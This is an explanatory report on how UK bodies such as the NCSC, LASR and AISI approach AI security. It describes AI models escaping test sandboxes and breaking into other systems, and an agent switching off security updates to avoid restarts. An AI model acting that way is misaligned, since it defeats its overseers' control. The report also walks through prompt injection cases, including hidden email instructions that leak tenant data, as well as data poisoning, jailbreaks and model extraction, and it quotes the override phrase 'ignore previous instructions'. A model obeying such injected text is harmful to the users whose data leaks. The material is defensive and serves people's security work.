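# The UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre's work on AI

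## The British bodies that work on AI security

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems from attack and misuse, and of protecting other systems from attackers who use AI. Four public bodies do most of this work in Britain. Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is the signals intelligence and cyber agency, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ that deals with the public. The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a partnership of government, universities and industry that dates from November 2024. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a civilian body that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The other bodies involved are a defence laboratory and a science department that the prime minister broke up in July 2026. Hardly any of these bodies can order a company to secure its AI, and much of the argument about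 them stems from this lack of power.

### What the term covers

In *AI Cybersecurity*, the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) at the University of Oxford looks at the field from three angles. "Security of AI" concerns the risks an organisation takes on when its own systems contain AI, such as someone tampering with the data or breaking into the model. "AI for security" is defenders' use of AI, for instance to detect an intrusion sooner. "AI-enabled threats" are attacks and frauds that AI makes faster, larger or more sophisticated, such as hacking with an AI assistant or deception with a faked face.

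At LASR's launch in November 2024, McFadden told a NATO conference that the United States had the year before publicly accused a state, for the first time, of using AI in its cyber operations (*Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster's speech*). The state was North Korea, which had tried to use AI to write malware faster and to scan for weaknesses it could exploit. Its aim was not new, and the NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them quicker and more efficient.

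These angles call for different people. Keeping strangers from corrupting a bank's chatbot takes engineers who understand how models learn, while finding out whether a foreign agency has started hacking with chatbots takes spies. British officials also use "AI security" to mean different parts of the work. NCSC's slides on AI standards, *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, limit the scope to cyber security risks to AI, which the Oxford centre calls "security of AI". The partnership's own account, LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*, covers threats "to and from AI". AISI spends much of its effort on what a criminal or a hostile state could do with somebody else's model.

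AI safety is the prevention of harm from AI systems, including harm that no attacker intends. A rough way to distinguish it from AI security is to check whether there is an adversary. If a model deletes a company's records because it misread its task, there is no adversary, and the failure is a matter for safety alone. Misuse, such as a criminal persuading a model to write malware, belongs to both fields.

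The AI Security Institute (AISI) works on both the misuse of AI and risks that arise from the models. In the written statement *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025), then science secretary, explained the institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security". He listed cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse among its concerns, and warned that risks may also come "from the models themselves". A year later, the institute was still working on risks from models. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) described AISI research into whether models could evade human control and how inclined they are to act against their developers' intentions.

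Some incidents cannot be classified as purely a safety problem or purely a security problem. In October 2026 a group of 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) after several organisations disclosed that their models had got out of poorly sealed test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. This can be read as a safety failure, since the models did what nobody wanted, or as sloppy security, since a stronger sandbox (a sealed environment for running untrusted software) would have held them. The signatories accepted both readings and asked for more safety research and better containment.

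### How attackers go after a machine-learning system

A machine-learning system gives an attacker all the usual software targets, plus some that ordinary software lacks, because it gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs fit the examples.

Data poisoning is tampering with a model's training data so that the model misbehaves. Developers of language models take much of their training text from the open web, where anybody can publish, so an attacker does not need to break into anything. In October 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment in which about 250 planted documents taught language models to produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The number needed stayed roughly the same from the smallest model they trained to one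 about twenty times larger. This was a surprise because many had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the data.

Crafted inputs exploit a finished model without altering its training. For example, a small, well-chosen change to a picture can make an image classifier put it in the wrong category. Researchers showed in 2018 that a few black and white stickers could make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Attackers of language models usually look for a "jailbreak", wording that gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four frontier models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be jailbroken for under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6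 Sol withstood the attempts.

Attackers can steal a model by breaking into its developer's network and copying the weights, which gives them the whole product. They can also send the model many queries and work backwards from the answers. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete layer of two older OpenAI models this way, for less than $20 in fees. That is a small part of a model, but no part was meant to be recoverable. Queries can also extract training data, because models memorise some of their training text. In 2023 researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word for ever, and it eventually began to produce passages of its training text, including real people's contact details.

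Prompt injection works because language models receive their instructions and the material they are to work on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell the two apart. An attacker who can get text in front of the model can therefore try to insert instructions of their own. In June 2025 the firm Aim Security disclosed such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the assistant could retrieve the email as background, follow the instructions and pass internal data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time it was disclosed.

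### Who answers to whom

The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* puts GCHQ "under the authority of the Secretary of State", who appoints a Director to run its operations. In law, that title can mean any senior minister. An old entry in the public database LittleSis, *GCHQ and Foreign & Commonwealth Office have a hierarchical relationship*, names the Foreign Secretary as the minister responsible day to day and the Prime Minister as responsible for intelligence overall. With a warrant, GCHQ can require telecommunications companies to help it intercept messages, but this power is for gathering intelligence and doesn't let GCHQ make a developer secure a model.

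The NCSC, which has operated since 2016, says it brought together parts of government, the domestic security service MI5 and GCHQ to form a single national technical authority for cyber security. It is part of GCHQ and answers to the same minister through the Director. It publishes advice, assesses threats and helps victims of serious attacks. In its slides it describes itself as "not a policy department or a regulator", and companies are not required to follow its advice.

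Any binding requirements come from Parliament, through departments and regulators. From February 2023 the main department was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which held both cyber security policy and AISI. After Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he merged DSIT with the business department and returned its digital work to the culture department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The cyber security policy team moved to the culture department, now the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), with its staff and funding, according to DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026). The merged business department's name now includes science and technology. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, described responsibility for technology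 policy as scattered across government and expert reaction as divided.

In early August the MP Chi Onwurah complained that ministers had not yet confirmed press reports of which DSIT teams would go where (Civil Service World, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, 2026). Departments can put a law before Parliament, which the NCSC cannot do. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns essential services, had passed its committee stage in the House of Lords by September 2026. In October the government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* noted that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would have to follow, so any duties on companies were still some way off.

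The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is an executive agency sponsored by the Ministry of Defence (Dstl, *Defence Science and Technology Laboratory*). An executive agency is a unit within a department that has its own management. Under Dstl's framework document (2025), the chief executive runs the laboratory on authority delegated by the ministry's top civil servant and must deliver the services that others commission from it. Dstl supplies science to defence and security customers and is not a regulator.

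LASR is harder to classify, partly because it is called a laboratory. McFadden announced it as a laboratory "at the University of Oxford", but Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* lists ten partners: the Foreign Office, DSIT, GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, an innovation consultancy. When an MP asked which department was in charge, Doughty (2024), in *Laboratory for AI Security Research*, replied for the Foreign Office that LASR was a programme led by that department and initially funded by the Integrated Security Fund, which several departments share. LASR therefore answers to the Foreign Secretary, as GCHQ does. It funds research and brings organisations together, but has no authority over the companies whose products its researchers study.

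AISI dates from November 2023 and developed within DSIT, under the science secretary, so the uncertainty Onwurah raised about DSIT's teams also applied to AISI. *Our Research Agenda*, published by the AI Security Institute, describes it as an "independent technical partner" to AI developers, testing their models before and after release and telling them what it finds. Access to the models depends on agreement with the companies, and neither that document nor Kyle's statement mentions any power to make a company hand one over.

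The bodies' stated roles overlap a good deal. AISI is a partner in LASR and works with the NCSC to identify attacks that AI could make possible. In another ministerial answer, *Laboratory for AI Security Research*, Vallance (2025) said the three coordinate "where there are shared objectives", which leaves each body free to decide when objectives are shared.

### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

- August 2022: the NCSC publishes principles for the security of machine learning.
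- February 2023: the government creates DSIT.
- Early November 2023: Britain hosts an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and sets up AISI as the AI Safety Institute.
- Late November 2023: the NCSC and foreign partner agencies publish "Guidelines for secure AI system development".
- January 2024: the NCSC publishes an assessment of AI's near-term effect on the cyber threat.
- 25 November 2024: McFadden launches LASR.
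- January 2025: DSIT publishes a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI.
- February 2025: Kyle renames AISI the AI Security Institute.
- April 2025: ETSI, a European standards body, publishes a technical specification based on the code.
- May 2025: the NCSC publishes an assessment of AI and the cyber threat to 2027.
- November 2025: ministers introduce the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.
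- July 2026: Burnham breaks up DSIT, and cyber security policy moves to DCMS.
- 19 October 2026: the government tables its amendment to the Bill on AI cyber incidents.
- Autumn 2026: the NCSC extends its forecast to 2028 in NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*.
- 3 November 2026: the NCSC's head warns of likely AI attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, as reported in AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026).
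- December 2026: Peter Haigh calls on all organisations to respond to frontier models in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

### Three approaches and four disputes

Britain is pursuing three approaches that came out of this history. The NCSC publishes guidance and asks the makers and users of AI to follow it. LASR funds research by universities and companies in partnership with the intelligence agencies. AISI, a civilian institute, tests models. Many officials support all three, but the case for additional money or staff is different for each.

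Supporters of these bodies disagree about whether voluntary guidance changes what organisations do, whether intelligence analysts or model testers are better placed to measure the threat, how the benefits of secrecy compare with its drawbacks, and whether the work belongs in one body or in several.

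## Security by published guidance: the 2023 guidelines

The NCSC publishes advice and tries to get other governments to publish it too. The main result is its *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which agencies from 18 countries issued together on 27 November 2023. The case for this approach depends on two claims, about how AI systems fail and how far a shared text can reach.

### The case for building security in

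In June 2023 the NCSC's chief executive called for AI developers to predict attacks and build in defences from the start, an approach usually called "secure by design". In *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House*, Cameron (2023) argued that nobody could rely on adding defences later and that users should not carry the risk alone. To support this, she recalled that in the 1990s people expected the internet to be benign and gave little thought to security. Criminals and hostile states still exploit some of the resulting weaknesses.

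Another reason the guidelines give for putting the burden on the maker is that a company buying an AI product usually cannot see enough of it, or does not know enough, to judge the risks. The maker can judge them better, and can protect every customer with one repair.

Many of the problems with AI systems also occur in other software. In August 2023 *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, by the NCSC researcher Martin R, described several recent cases, many of which established security practice could have prevented. (The NCSC often gives only the first names and initials of its technical staff.) The three cases below did not involve fooling a model. Developers often save models in a format called Pickle, which can carry program code, so opening a downloaded model may run an attacker's program. In December 2022 somebody uploaded malicious files to a public code library under the same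 name as a component of PyTorch, a popular tool for building models. Installation software normally used the public library's version instead of PyTorch's own, so many users installed the fake, which contained code to extract sensitive information from their machines. In March 2023 researchers found a flaw in MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects, that let a remote attacker read any file on the server.

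These cases support the claim that AI systems often fail in the same ways as other software. They don't show that most failures are of this kind, because Martin R chose examples and did not count incidents. One case in the same post is harder to classify. A program called MathGPT turned users' questions into code and ran it. A researcher used a prompt to make it run their own code and obtained a secret key. The researcher had to manipulate the model, but the damage came from a mistake much older than language models, which is running unchecked text as code.

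The argument for shared guidelines is mostly about where AI developers are based. A small number of companies, most of them American, make the models that British firms build on, and a British rule would reach them only through their business in Britain. If agencies in many countries publish the same practices, a developer can follow one list, and customers in Estonia and Singapore can ask for the same things. The NCSC described the guidelines as the first of their kind "to be agreed globally" in its press release for the launch, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. The drawback is that the guidelines are not binding, whereas a national law would cover fewer companies but could carry penalties for those that broke it.

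### From the 2022 principles to the signatures

Many of the ideas in the guidelines come from the NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), which the agency published three months before ChatGPT appeared. Its staff followed a generic machine-learning project from design to retirement and looked for places where an adversary could attack. Kate S, who led the agency's data science research, explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* that software security relies on understanding how a component works, which is hard with machine learning. The NCSC warned that many defences in the academic literature were imperfect or untested outside research. The principles also left out reinforcement learning, training by trial and error that developers now use heavily on language models.

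One of the NCSC's 2022 principles advised developers to limit what an adversary could find out about a system. If a company reveals which free model it has adapted, an attacker can download that model, develop an attack on it at leisure and then try the attack on the company. This advice is in tension with the "radical transparency" that the NCSC and its partners wanted developers to embrace a year later. A company can partly follow both by telling customers about known flaws and how it handles their data while keeping its design private, but each provider has to decide how much to disclose.

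The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 was the political occasion for the guidelines. *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, by Claire W, says that the summit stressed secure by design and that the guidelines made it their key principle. The NCSC led the work and developed the text with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American civilian cyber agency. Claire W presented the guidelines as a complement to the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and to voluntary commitments that leading American AI companies had made that year.

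The document lists 23 agencies and ministries from 18 countries. The United States has three (CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI), while Estonia, Japan and Poland have two each. Agencies from every G7 country signed, along with Australia, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Norway and Czechia. Chile was the only Latin American country and Nigeria the only African one. China, India and Brazil did not sign, although all three had joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks earlier that month. The guidelines therefore have wide support among Britain's allies but little elsewhere, and no Chinese agency tells the country's developers to follow them.

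Seventeen companies and research organisations contributed to the guidelines, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The list does not include Amazon or Meta, whose Llama models were then among the most popular that anyone could download.

### What the guidelines recommend

The agencies wrote the guidelines for "providers", meaning anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. OpenAI is a provider, and so is a garden centre that runs its own chatbot on an OpenAI model. A provider that cannot remove a risk should tell its customers about it and advise them on using the product securely.

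The guidelines contain seventeen recommendations, grouped into four stages of a system's life. As a rough test, a recommendation is specific to AI if it would not make sense for a program without a model.

| Stage | Recommendation | Attack or failure it addresses | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Raise staff awareness | Mistakes by developers who do not know the attacks | Mixed |
| Design | Model the threats | Attacks that nobody planned for | Mixed |
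| Design | Design for security as well as function | Malicious components; an attacker steering the system's actions | Mixed |
| Design | Weigh security when choosing a model | Crafted inputs; models of doubtful origin | AI-specific |
| Development | Secure the supply chain | Malicious packages, models and data | Ordinary |
| Development | Track and protect assets | Theft of, or tampering with, models, prompts and logs | Ordinary |
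| Development | Document data, models and prompts | Unnoticed tampering; use outside the intended scope | Mixed |
| Development | Manage technical debt | Weaknesses left by rushed engineering | Ordinary |
| Deployment | Secure the infrastructure | Break-ins | Ordinary |
| Deployment | Protect the model continuously | Theft of weights; extraction of the model or its data through queries | AI-specific |
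| Deployment | Prepare for incidents | Slow or confused response to an attack | Ordinary |
| Deployment | Release responsibly | Flaws that attackers find before the maker does | Mixed |
| Deployment | Make secure use easy | Unsafe settings and malicious use | Ordinary |
| Operation and maintenance | Monitor behaviour | Intrusions; drift in the model's performance | Mixed |
| Operation and maintenance | Monitor inputs | Crafted inputs and misuse | Mixed |
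| Operation and maintenance | Update securely | Unpatched flaws; new versions that behave differently | Mixed |
| Operation and maintenance | Share lessons | The same attack succeeding elsewhere | Ordinary |

By this test, seven recommendations are ordinary cyber security, eight are ordinary practices with something added for AI, and two are specific to AI. This fits the NCSC's view that most of the work of securing AI is familiar.

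**Design.** Providers should first decide whether AI is the best tool for the task. They should then work out how a misbehaving model would affect their users and business, and limit what the model can set in motion, such as changing files or sending output to other systems. These limits reduce what a successful attacker can do, though they do not prevent the attack. Providers should treat models from elsewhere as untrusted code and isolate them, which deals with much of the Pickle problem. They should also consider whether to use a simpler model, whose outputs are easier to explain, and whether to harden the model by training it on crafted inputs.

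**Development.** This stage is largely about tracking where components and data came from. Under the guidelines, providers check their components, hold suppliers to the standards they set for other software and keep an alternative ready for critical systems. They document their training data, models and prompts, including cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file will almost certainly change the code, so a provider with the hash of a clean model can recognise a doctored copy. The part specific to AI is mainly the list of assets to protect, which includes prompts, user feedback and logs, since logs may contain anything that customers typed.

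**Deployment.** A paying customer can extract a model through queries even when ordinary access controls keep intruders away from its weights, so the agencies also recommend controls on the query interface to detect and block such attempts. For very sensitive data they mention differential privacy, which adds random noise so that an observer can learn very little about whether any one person's record was in the data. They acknowledge that such guarantees can be difficult or expensive to provide. They advise providers to release a system only after security tests, including attacks by a friendly "red team", and to give customers good audit logs at no extra charge.

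**Operation and maintenance.** Under the guidelines, providers should log inputs, look for any crafted to manipulate the model, and watch for changes in the model's behaviour. The agencies want automated updates by default, as is normal in cyber security, but updates are harder than with other software because a new version of a model can respond differently to the same input. Providers should therefore test a major update as a new version and help customers try it in advance.

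The agencies repeatedly call for "appropriate" checks, restrictions and controls, usually without saying how much would be enough. The wording is probably vague because the text had to cover every kind of machine learning and be acceptable to 23 agencies. As a result, two firms could follow the guidelines in good faith and end up with very different levels of protection.

### A worked example: the assistant in the inbox

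The guidelines are mainly for firms that use a hosted model instead of building their own. For example, a lettings agency that manages rented homes might pay for access to a language model on a developer's servers. It connects the model to staff email and to its tenant database, which holds bank details and references. When somebody writes in about a repair or a deposit, the model reads the message, searches for anything relevant and drafts a reply.

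At the design stage the firm lists what could go wrong. Tenants' data will go to the model's developer, so the firm looks into the developer's security and decides which details to send. It lets the assistant read records but not change them, and draft replies but not send them.

During development, the programmers get their connecting software from a verified source to avoid packages such as chatgpt-api, one of Martin R's examples, which contained code to steal users' credentials. They also store the key to the firm's model account securely and keep a record of the assistant's standing instructions.

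Before deployment, the firm restricts the assistant to staff who handle tenancies, has a tester send it hostile emails and prepares a plan for switching it off. Once the assistant is in use, the firm logs each email it reads and each record it opens. The firm repeats the tests whenever the developer changes the model.

These steps protect against many attacks. They keep out the fake package, make the account key harder for a thief to find, and prevent an outsider from simply logging in and questioning the assistant. If something goes wrong, the logs will help the firm find out what the attacker saw.

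Suppose a stranger emails to ask about a flat and includes instructions, in white text on a white background, to find recent tenants' bank details and put them in the reply. The assistant may well follow them. If the firm let it send replies on its own, it would then send the details to the stranger. Because an employee has to click "send", the firm can still stop the leak, but someone who has already dealt with dozens of emails that afternoon may well not read the draft properly.

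In a less obvious attack, the hidden paragraph might give a new account number for rent payments and tell the assistant to use it from now on. Weeks later, the assistant searches the mailbox while answering a real tenant, finds the old email and copies the false number into an otherwise normal reply, so the employee has little reason to suspect anything.

The firm could reduce the risk further by having ordinary software, with no model in it, decide which record to open after the tenant has logged in. An email address is not enough to identify the tenant, because senders can forge it. Hidden instructions could then no longer expose other tenants' records, but the assistant would be less useful because it could not search the mailbox or compare several tenancies. Other risks are outside the firm's control. It cannot tell whether somebody poisoned the model's training data, and a break-in at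 the developer could expose any tenant data the developer has kept. The firm can only ask about these risks before it signs the contract.

### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, addressed this problem in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He was writing for security professionals, many of whom assumed that prompt injection resembled an older problem they already knew how to solve.

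SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A careless programmer might build a web page that asks for a surname and pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types a piece of SQL instead of a surname can then make the database reveal or alter its contents. A "parameterised query" prevents this. The programmer gives the database the command with a gap where the surname belongs, and supplies the surname separately. Because the command is already fixed, the database treats whatever goes in the gap as a surname, even if it looks like SQL.

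Language models do not separate instructions from data, because both reach them as a single stream of text and the models only predict what comes next. Developers can mark which part is which and train the model to prioritise the instructions. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in an email, but the training only instils a tendency, and an attacker can keep looking for wording that overcomes it. No wording can overcome a parameterised query. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way programmers have learned to mitigate SQL injection.

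Experimental evidence supports this pessimism. In October 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. According to the original papers, almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences. When Nasr's team adapted its attacks to each defence, it got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

A system can still be more secure than the model inside it. David C points to 2025 work by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. In their design, one model plans the steps from the user's request alone, and a second model, which has no access to tools, reads untrusted text such as emails and web pages. Ordinary code carries out the plan and checks where each piece of data may go. A hostile email can still put false information into the result, but it cannot add a step to the plan. The design works well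 when the user's request determines the steps, but it is poorly suited to an assistant that has to read an email to find out what to do, which is what the lettings agency wanted.

David C advises thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged component that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they should assume that an attacker may gain the use of every tool the model has, and limit those tools in conventional code. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing somebody's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A firm's assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the firm would let that stranger do.

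Other measures lower the odds of a successful attack. Marking outside text as data helps somewhat. Attackers usually need several attempts, so failed tool calls are worth investigating. David C has less faith in filters that block phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because there are endless ways to say the same thing. He also tells readers to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. An organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have to do the task without a language model.

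The post ends with the history of SQL injection. Researchers first described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, by which time SQL was at the core of many websites but few were protected. Defaults improved only after a decade of leaks. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add generative AI to most of their applications.

The NCSC knew before it published the guidelines that prompt injection might be inherent in large language models. David C raised the possibility in August 2023 in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, using the example of a bank's assistant that reads a hidden instruction in a payment reference and sends the customer's money to the attacker. Three months later, the guidelines named prompt injection only once, as an example of an attack on machine learning, and did not mention that it might be impossible to fix. They did give the right precaution,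 restricting what an AI component can do, but a reader with only the guidelines could not have known how much depends on it.

### The joint guidance that followed

Claire W had promised that the NCSC and CISA would review the guidelines regularly. In May 2024 the NCSC reissued its own principles as *Machine learning principles*. Their headings largely match the guidelines' four stages, and they list prompt injection among the threats. The more detailed technical advice came in joint documents from a much smaller group, all from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

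Seven agencies from all five countries wrote the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) for organisations that run somebody else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud. It turns general advice into specific measures. To protect a model's weights, for example, an organisation should encrypt them, keep the encryption keys in a dedicated hardware device and require two people for any access. It should inspect a downloaded model in a separate, secure zone before allowing it onto the main network, and should require the model's developer to supply an analysis of the likely threats. The document expressly excludes organisations that rely on AI systems deployed by others, so the lettings agency would get little from it.

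A year later the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), published by six agencies, this time without Canada, set out ten practices for protecting data. It recommends that organisations keep a tamper-evident record of where their data came from, sign datasets digitally and consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data. These measures make it hard to alter signed data unnoticed. They do much less about data that was poisoned before it was signed, because a signature cannot show that the contents were clean. The agencies advise checking data "as much as possible" before taking it in, but this leaves a large gap for a model trained on much of the open web, because very few documents can be enough to poison it. They also cover data drift, in which the data a system receives in use gradually diverges from its training data, even without an attacker.

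The third document is about agents, AI systems that plan and act without continuous human involvement. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May 2026 on behalf of six agencies from all five countries. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and so gains all of the agent's access. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action. In another example, which involves no attacker, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible turns off security updates to avoid restarts.

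The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, only the privileges it needs and credentials that expire. A person should approve any high-impact action, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies concede that existing tests are too immature to validate an agent's security reliably. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC called again in August for sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls.

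The May document also changes the advice. In 2023 the agencies mostly told providers how to build a system securely and left them to decide what to use it for. They now say that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". According to Greenberg, the NCSC added that an agent is not ready for deployment if an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. Read strictly, that would rule out many agents, since, as Cameron pointed out in 2023, even the creators of language models do not fully know what happens inside them. The lettings agency could keep an assistant that drafts replies for staff to check. An agent that searched tenants' bank details and answered emails by itself would go against the agencies' advice, even if the firm had carefully followed the 2023 guidelines when building it.

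## Security by research partnership: the Laboratory for AI Security Research

The Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to keep AI agents to low-risk tasks because nobody yet knows how to secure them for much else. LASR funds research that might find ways to secure them for riskier tasks, which better-written guidance can't do.

### The case that ministers made

McFadden, then a senior Cabinet Office minister, launched LASR in a speech that was mostly about Russia. He described cyber attacks that had hit Ukraine's electricity grid, airports and mobile networks and, in some cases, disabled the air raid warnings in Kyiv. He said groups aligned with the Russian state had claimed at least nine attacks on NATO countries. He expected hostile states to use AI in the same contest, and presented LASR as a way to "stay one step ahead in this new AI arms race".

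McFadden's only example of a state using AI in this way was North Korea. The Russian attacks suggest that hostile states will use whatever works, but he did not say that any of them involved AI. He acknowledged that the full impact of AI was "as yet unknown". That uncertainty is a good reason to pay researchers to study the impact, though it is somewhat at odds with talk of an arms race. The break-ins by AI models that prompted the scientists' open letter of October 2026 have since strengthened the case for research.

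McFadden said that LASR would bring together experts from industry, universities and government, but he did not explain why the intelligence agencies should not do the research themselves. The best argument for the partnership is probably that each group has something the others lack. GCHQ can see what hostile states are attempting, but many of the people who best understand how neural networks fail work in universities or AI companies, and the companies also run the systems that need protecting. If the agencies can describe a problem in general terms, a student can work on it without a security clearance. For example, a student could look for signs of tampering in a model without knowing which country GCHQ suspects. Businesses could use the results too, and some of the students might later join the agencies.

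This argument assumes that the agencies are willing to describe their problems, and that work on general problems helps with their specific ones. The second assumption is plausible for AI, since intelligence agencies and banks increasingly use the same few kinds of model.

Intelligence work gives the agencies another reason to be interested. ADS's *UK launches LASR at NATO Cyber Defence Conference* quotes McFadden as saying that AI "presents opportunities for intelligence agencies to collect, analyse and produce more useful intelligence", though the published speech does not include this line. An agency that wants to use AI on secret material needs to know that nobody has tampered with the model, so research on securing AI would help it attack as well as defend. LASR describes government's role as working with companies on "dual-use" tools, those with both civilian and military or intelligence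 uses.

GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, joined a LASR discussion at the RSA Conference, a large security trade event in San Francisco. Plexal's *Director GCHQ joins LASR roundtable on resilience and commercial potential* (2025) gives the company's summary of the conclusions, not her words. Participants wanted companies to hear sooner what the security agencies need. By Plexal's account, investment in AI security was nearly doubling each year, but few organisations were buying the products. Plexal suggested that governments could help through their purchasing and standards.

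If few organisations are buying AI security products, the field may need buyers more than new inventions. A company that does not think its chatbot is at risk won't pay to protect it, however good the product. Research can still help by showing buyers that an attack works, but a government that made security a condition of its own contracts would create customers directly. Several of LASR's partners in government buy AI systems and could do this.

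### £8.22 million and the hope of more

LASR began with £8.22 million from the Integrated Security Fund. Officials called this a "catalytic" model. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* explains that this means an initial government investment that should attract substantial participation from industry. Civil Service World reported that the government "encouraged" companies to invest in later research. The government also planned to work with like-minded countries, starting with the Five Eyes and NATO allies.

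The sum is modest for a field where computing and experienced staff are expensive, but it can pay for a fair number of students. At the usual British rates, a home student costs roughly £25,000 a year in stipend and fees, so ten would cost about £1 million over four years. LASR has not published a breakdown of its spending and may well pay its students more than the usual rate.

Neither McFadden nor the university set a target for private money, which makes the catalytic model hard to judge. Cash, staff time, software or advice from a company could all count as participation. Some of the work might also have happened without LASR, since companies that sell AI already have reasons to study its security.

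The ten partners named at the launch do not all appear on other lists. The University of Oxford lists eight, omitting Dstl and AISI. LASR's own launch notice (LASR, 2024) lists five, counting the whole of government as one. A later Plexal page names the Foreign Office and DSIT but otherwise refers only to "intelligence agencies". Partners were probably omitted for brevity, not because they had left. AISI, for instance, includes LASR among the parts of government with which it has built partnerships. *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security*, a report of the launch, said that AISI seemed to cover much of the same ground.

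### What the universities and Plexal do

Horton (2024) reported on the new partnership in *Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security* on 19 December 2024, around the time the four organisations that carry out the programme held their first joint event. Plexal's *LASR work commences* sets out what each organisation had agreed to do.

At **Oxford**, five departments (computer science, engineering, mathematics, physics and statistics) support a first group of ten doctoral students, who work on the theory and practice of securing machine learning. David De Roure, a professor of e-research, is the academic director. The university's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre studies AI supply chains and how well countries have prepared.

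Doctoral training is slow compared with how quickly the threat changes. A student who started in October 2025 would normally finish in about 2029, a year after the NCSC's latest forecast ends. But students publish before they finish, and a country that wants experts in 2029 has to start training them several years earlier. Physicists and statisticians may also bring methods that few security specialists know.

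**Queen's University Belfast** contributes its Centre for Secure Information Technologies, which was already working on malware detection and formal verification. An attacker can add harmless-looking data to a malicious program until a machine-learning detector classes it as safe, while the program still does its damage. The Belfast researchers try to make detectors that such changes do not fool. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has some property for every input in a given range. The researchers apply it to groups of AI models in self-driving vehicles, where a proof could cover situations that nobody thought to include in a test drive. Proofs about neural networks quickly become unmanageable as the networks grow, so the method is better suited to a small vision model than to a large language model. For LASR, Queen's is adding a workshop where companies and academics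 can build and demonstrate AI security technology.

**The Alan Turing Institute**, the national institute for data science and AI, studies weaknesses in models, ways of detecting interference and safeguards against malicious use. Interference is hard to detect because someone can plant a hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor, that appears only in response to a particular phrase, so the model may pass every ordinary test. The institute also runs research programmes with academics elsewhere in Britain and in closely allied countries, and LASR has invited other universities to get in touch, so some of the research may take place at institutions that are not on any of the lists.

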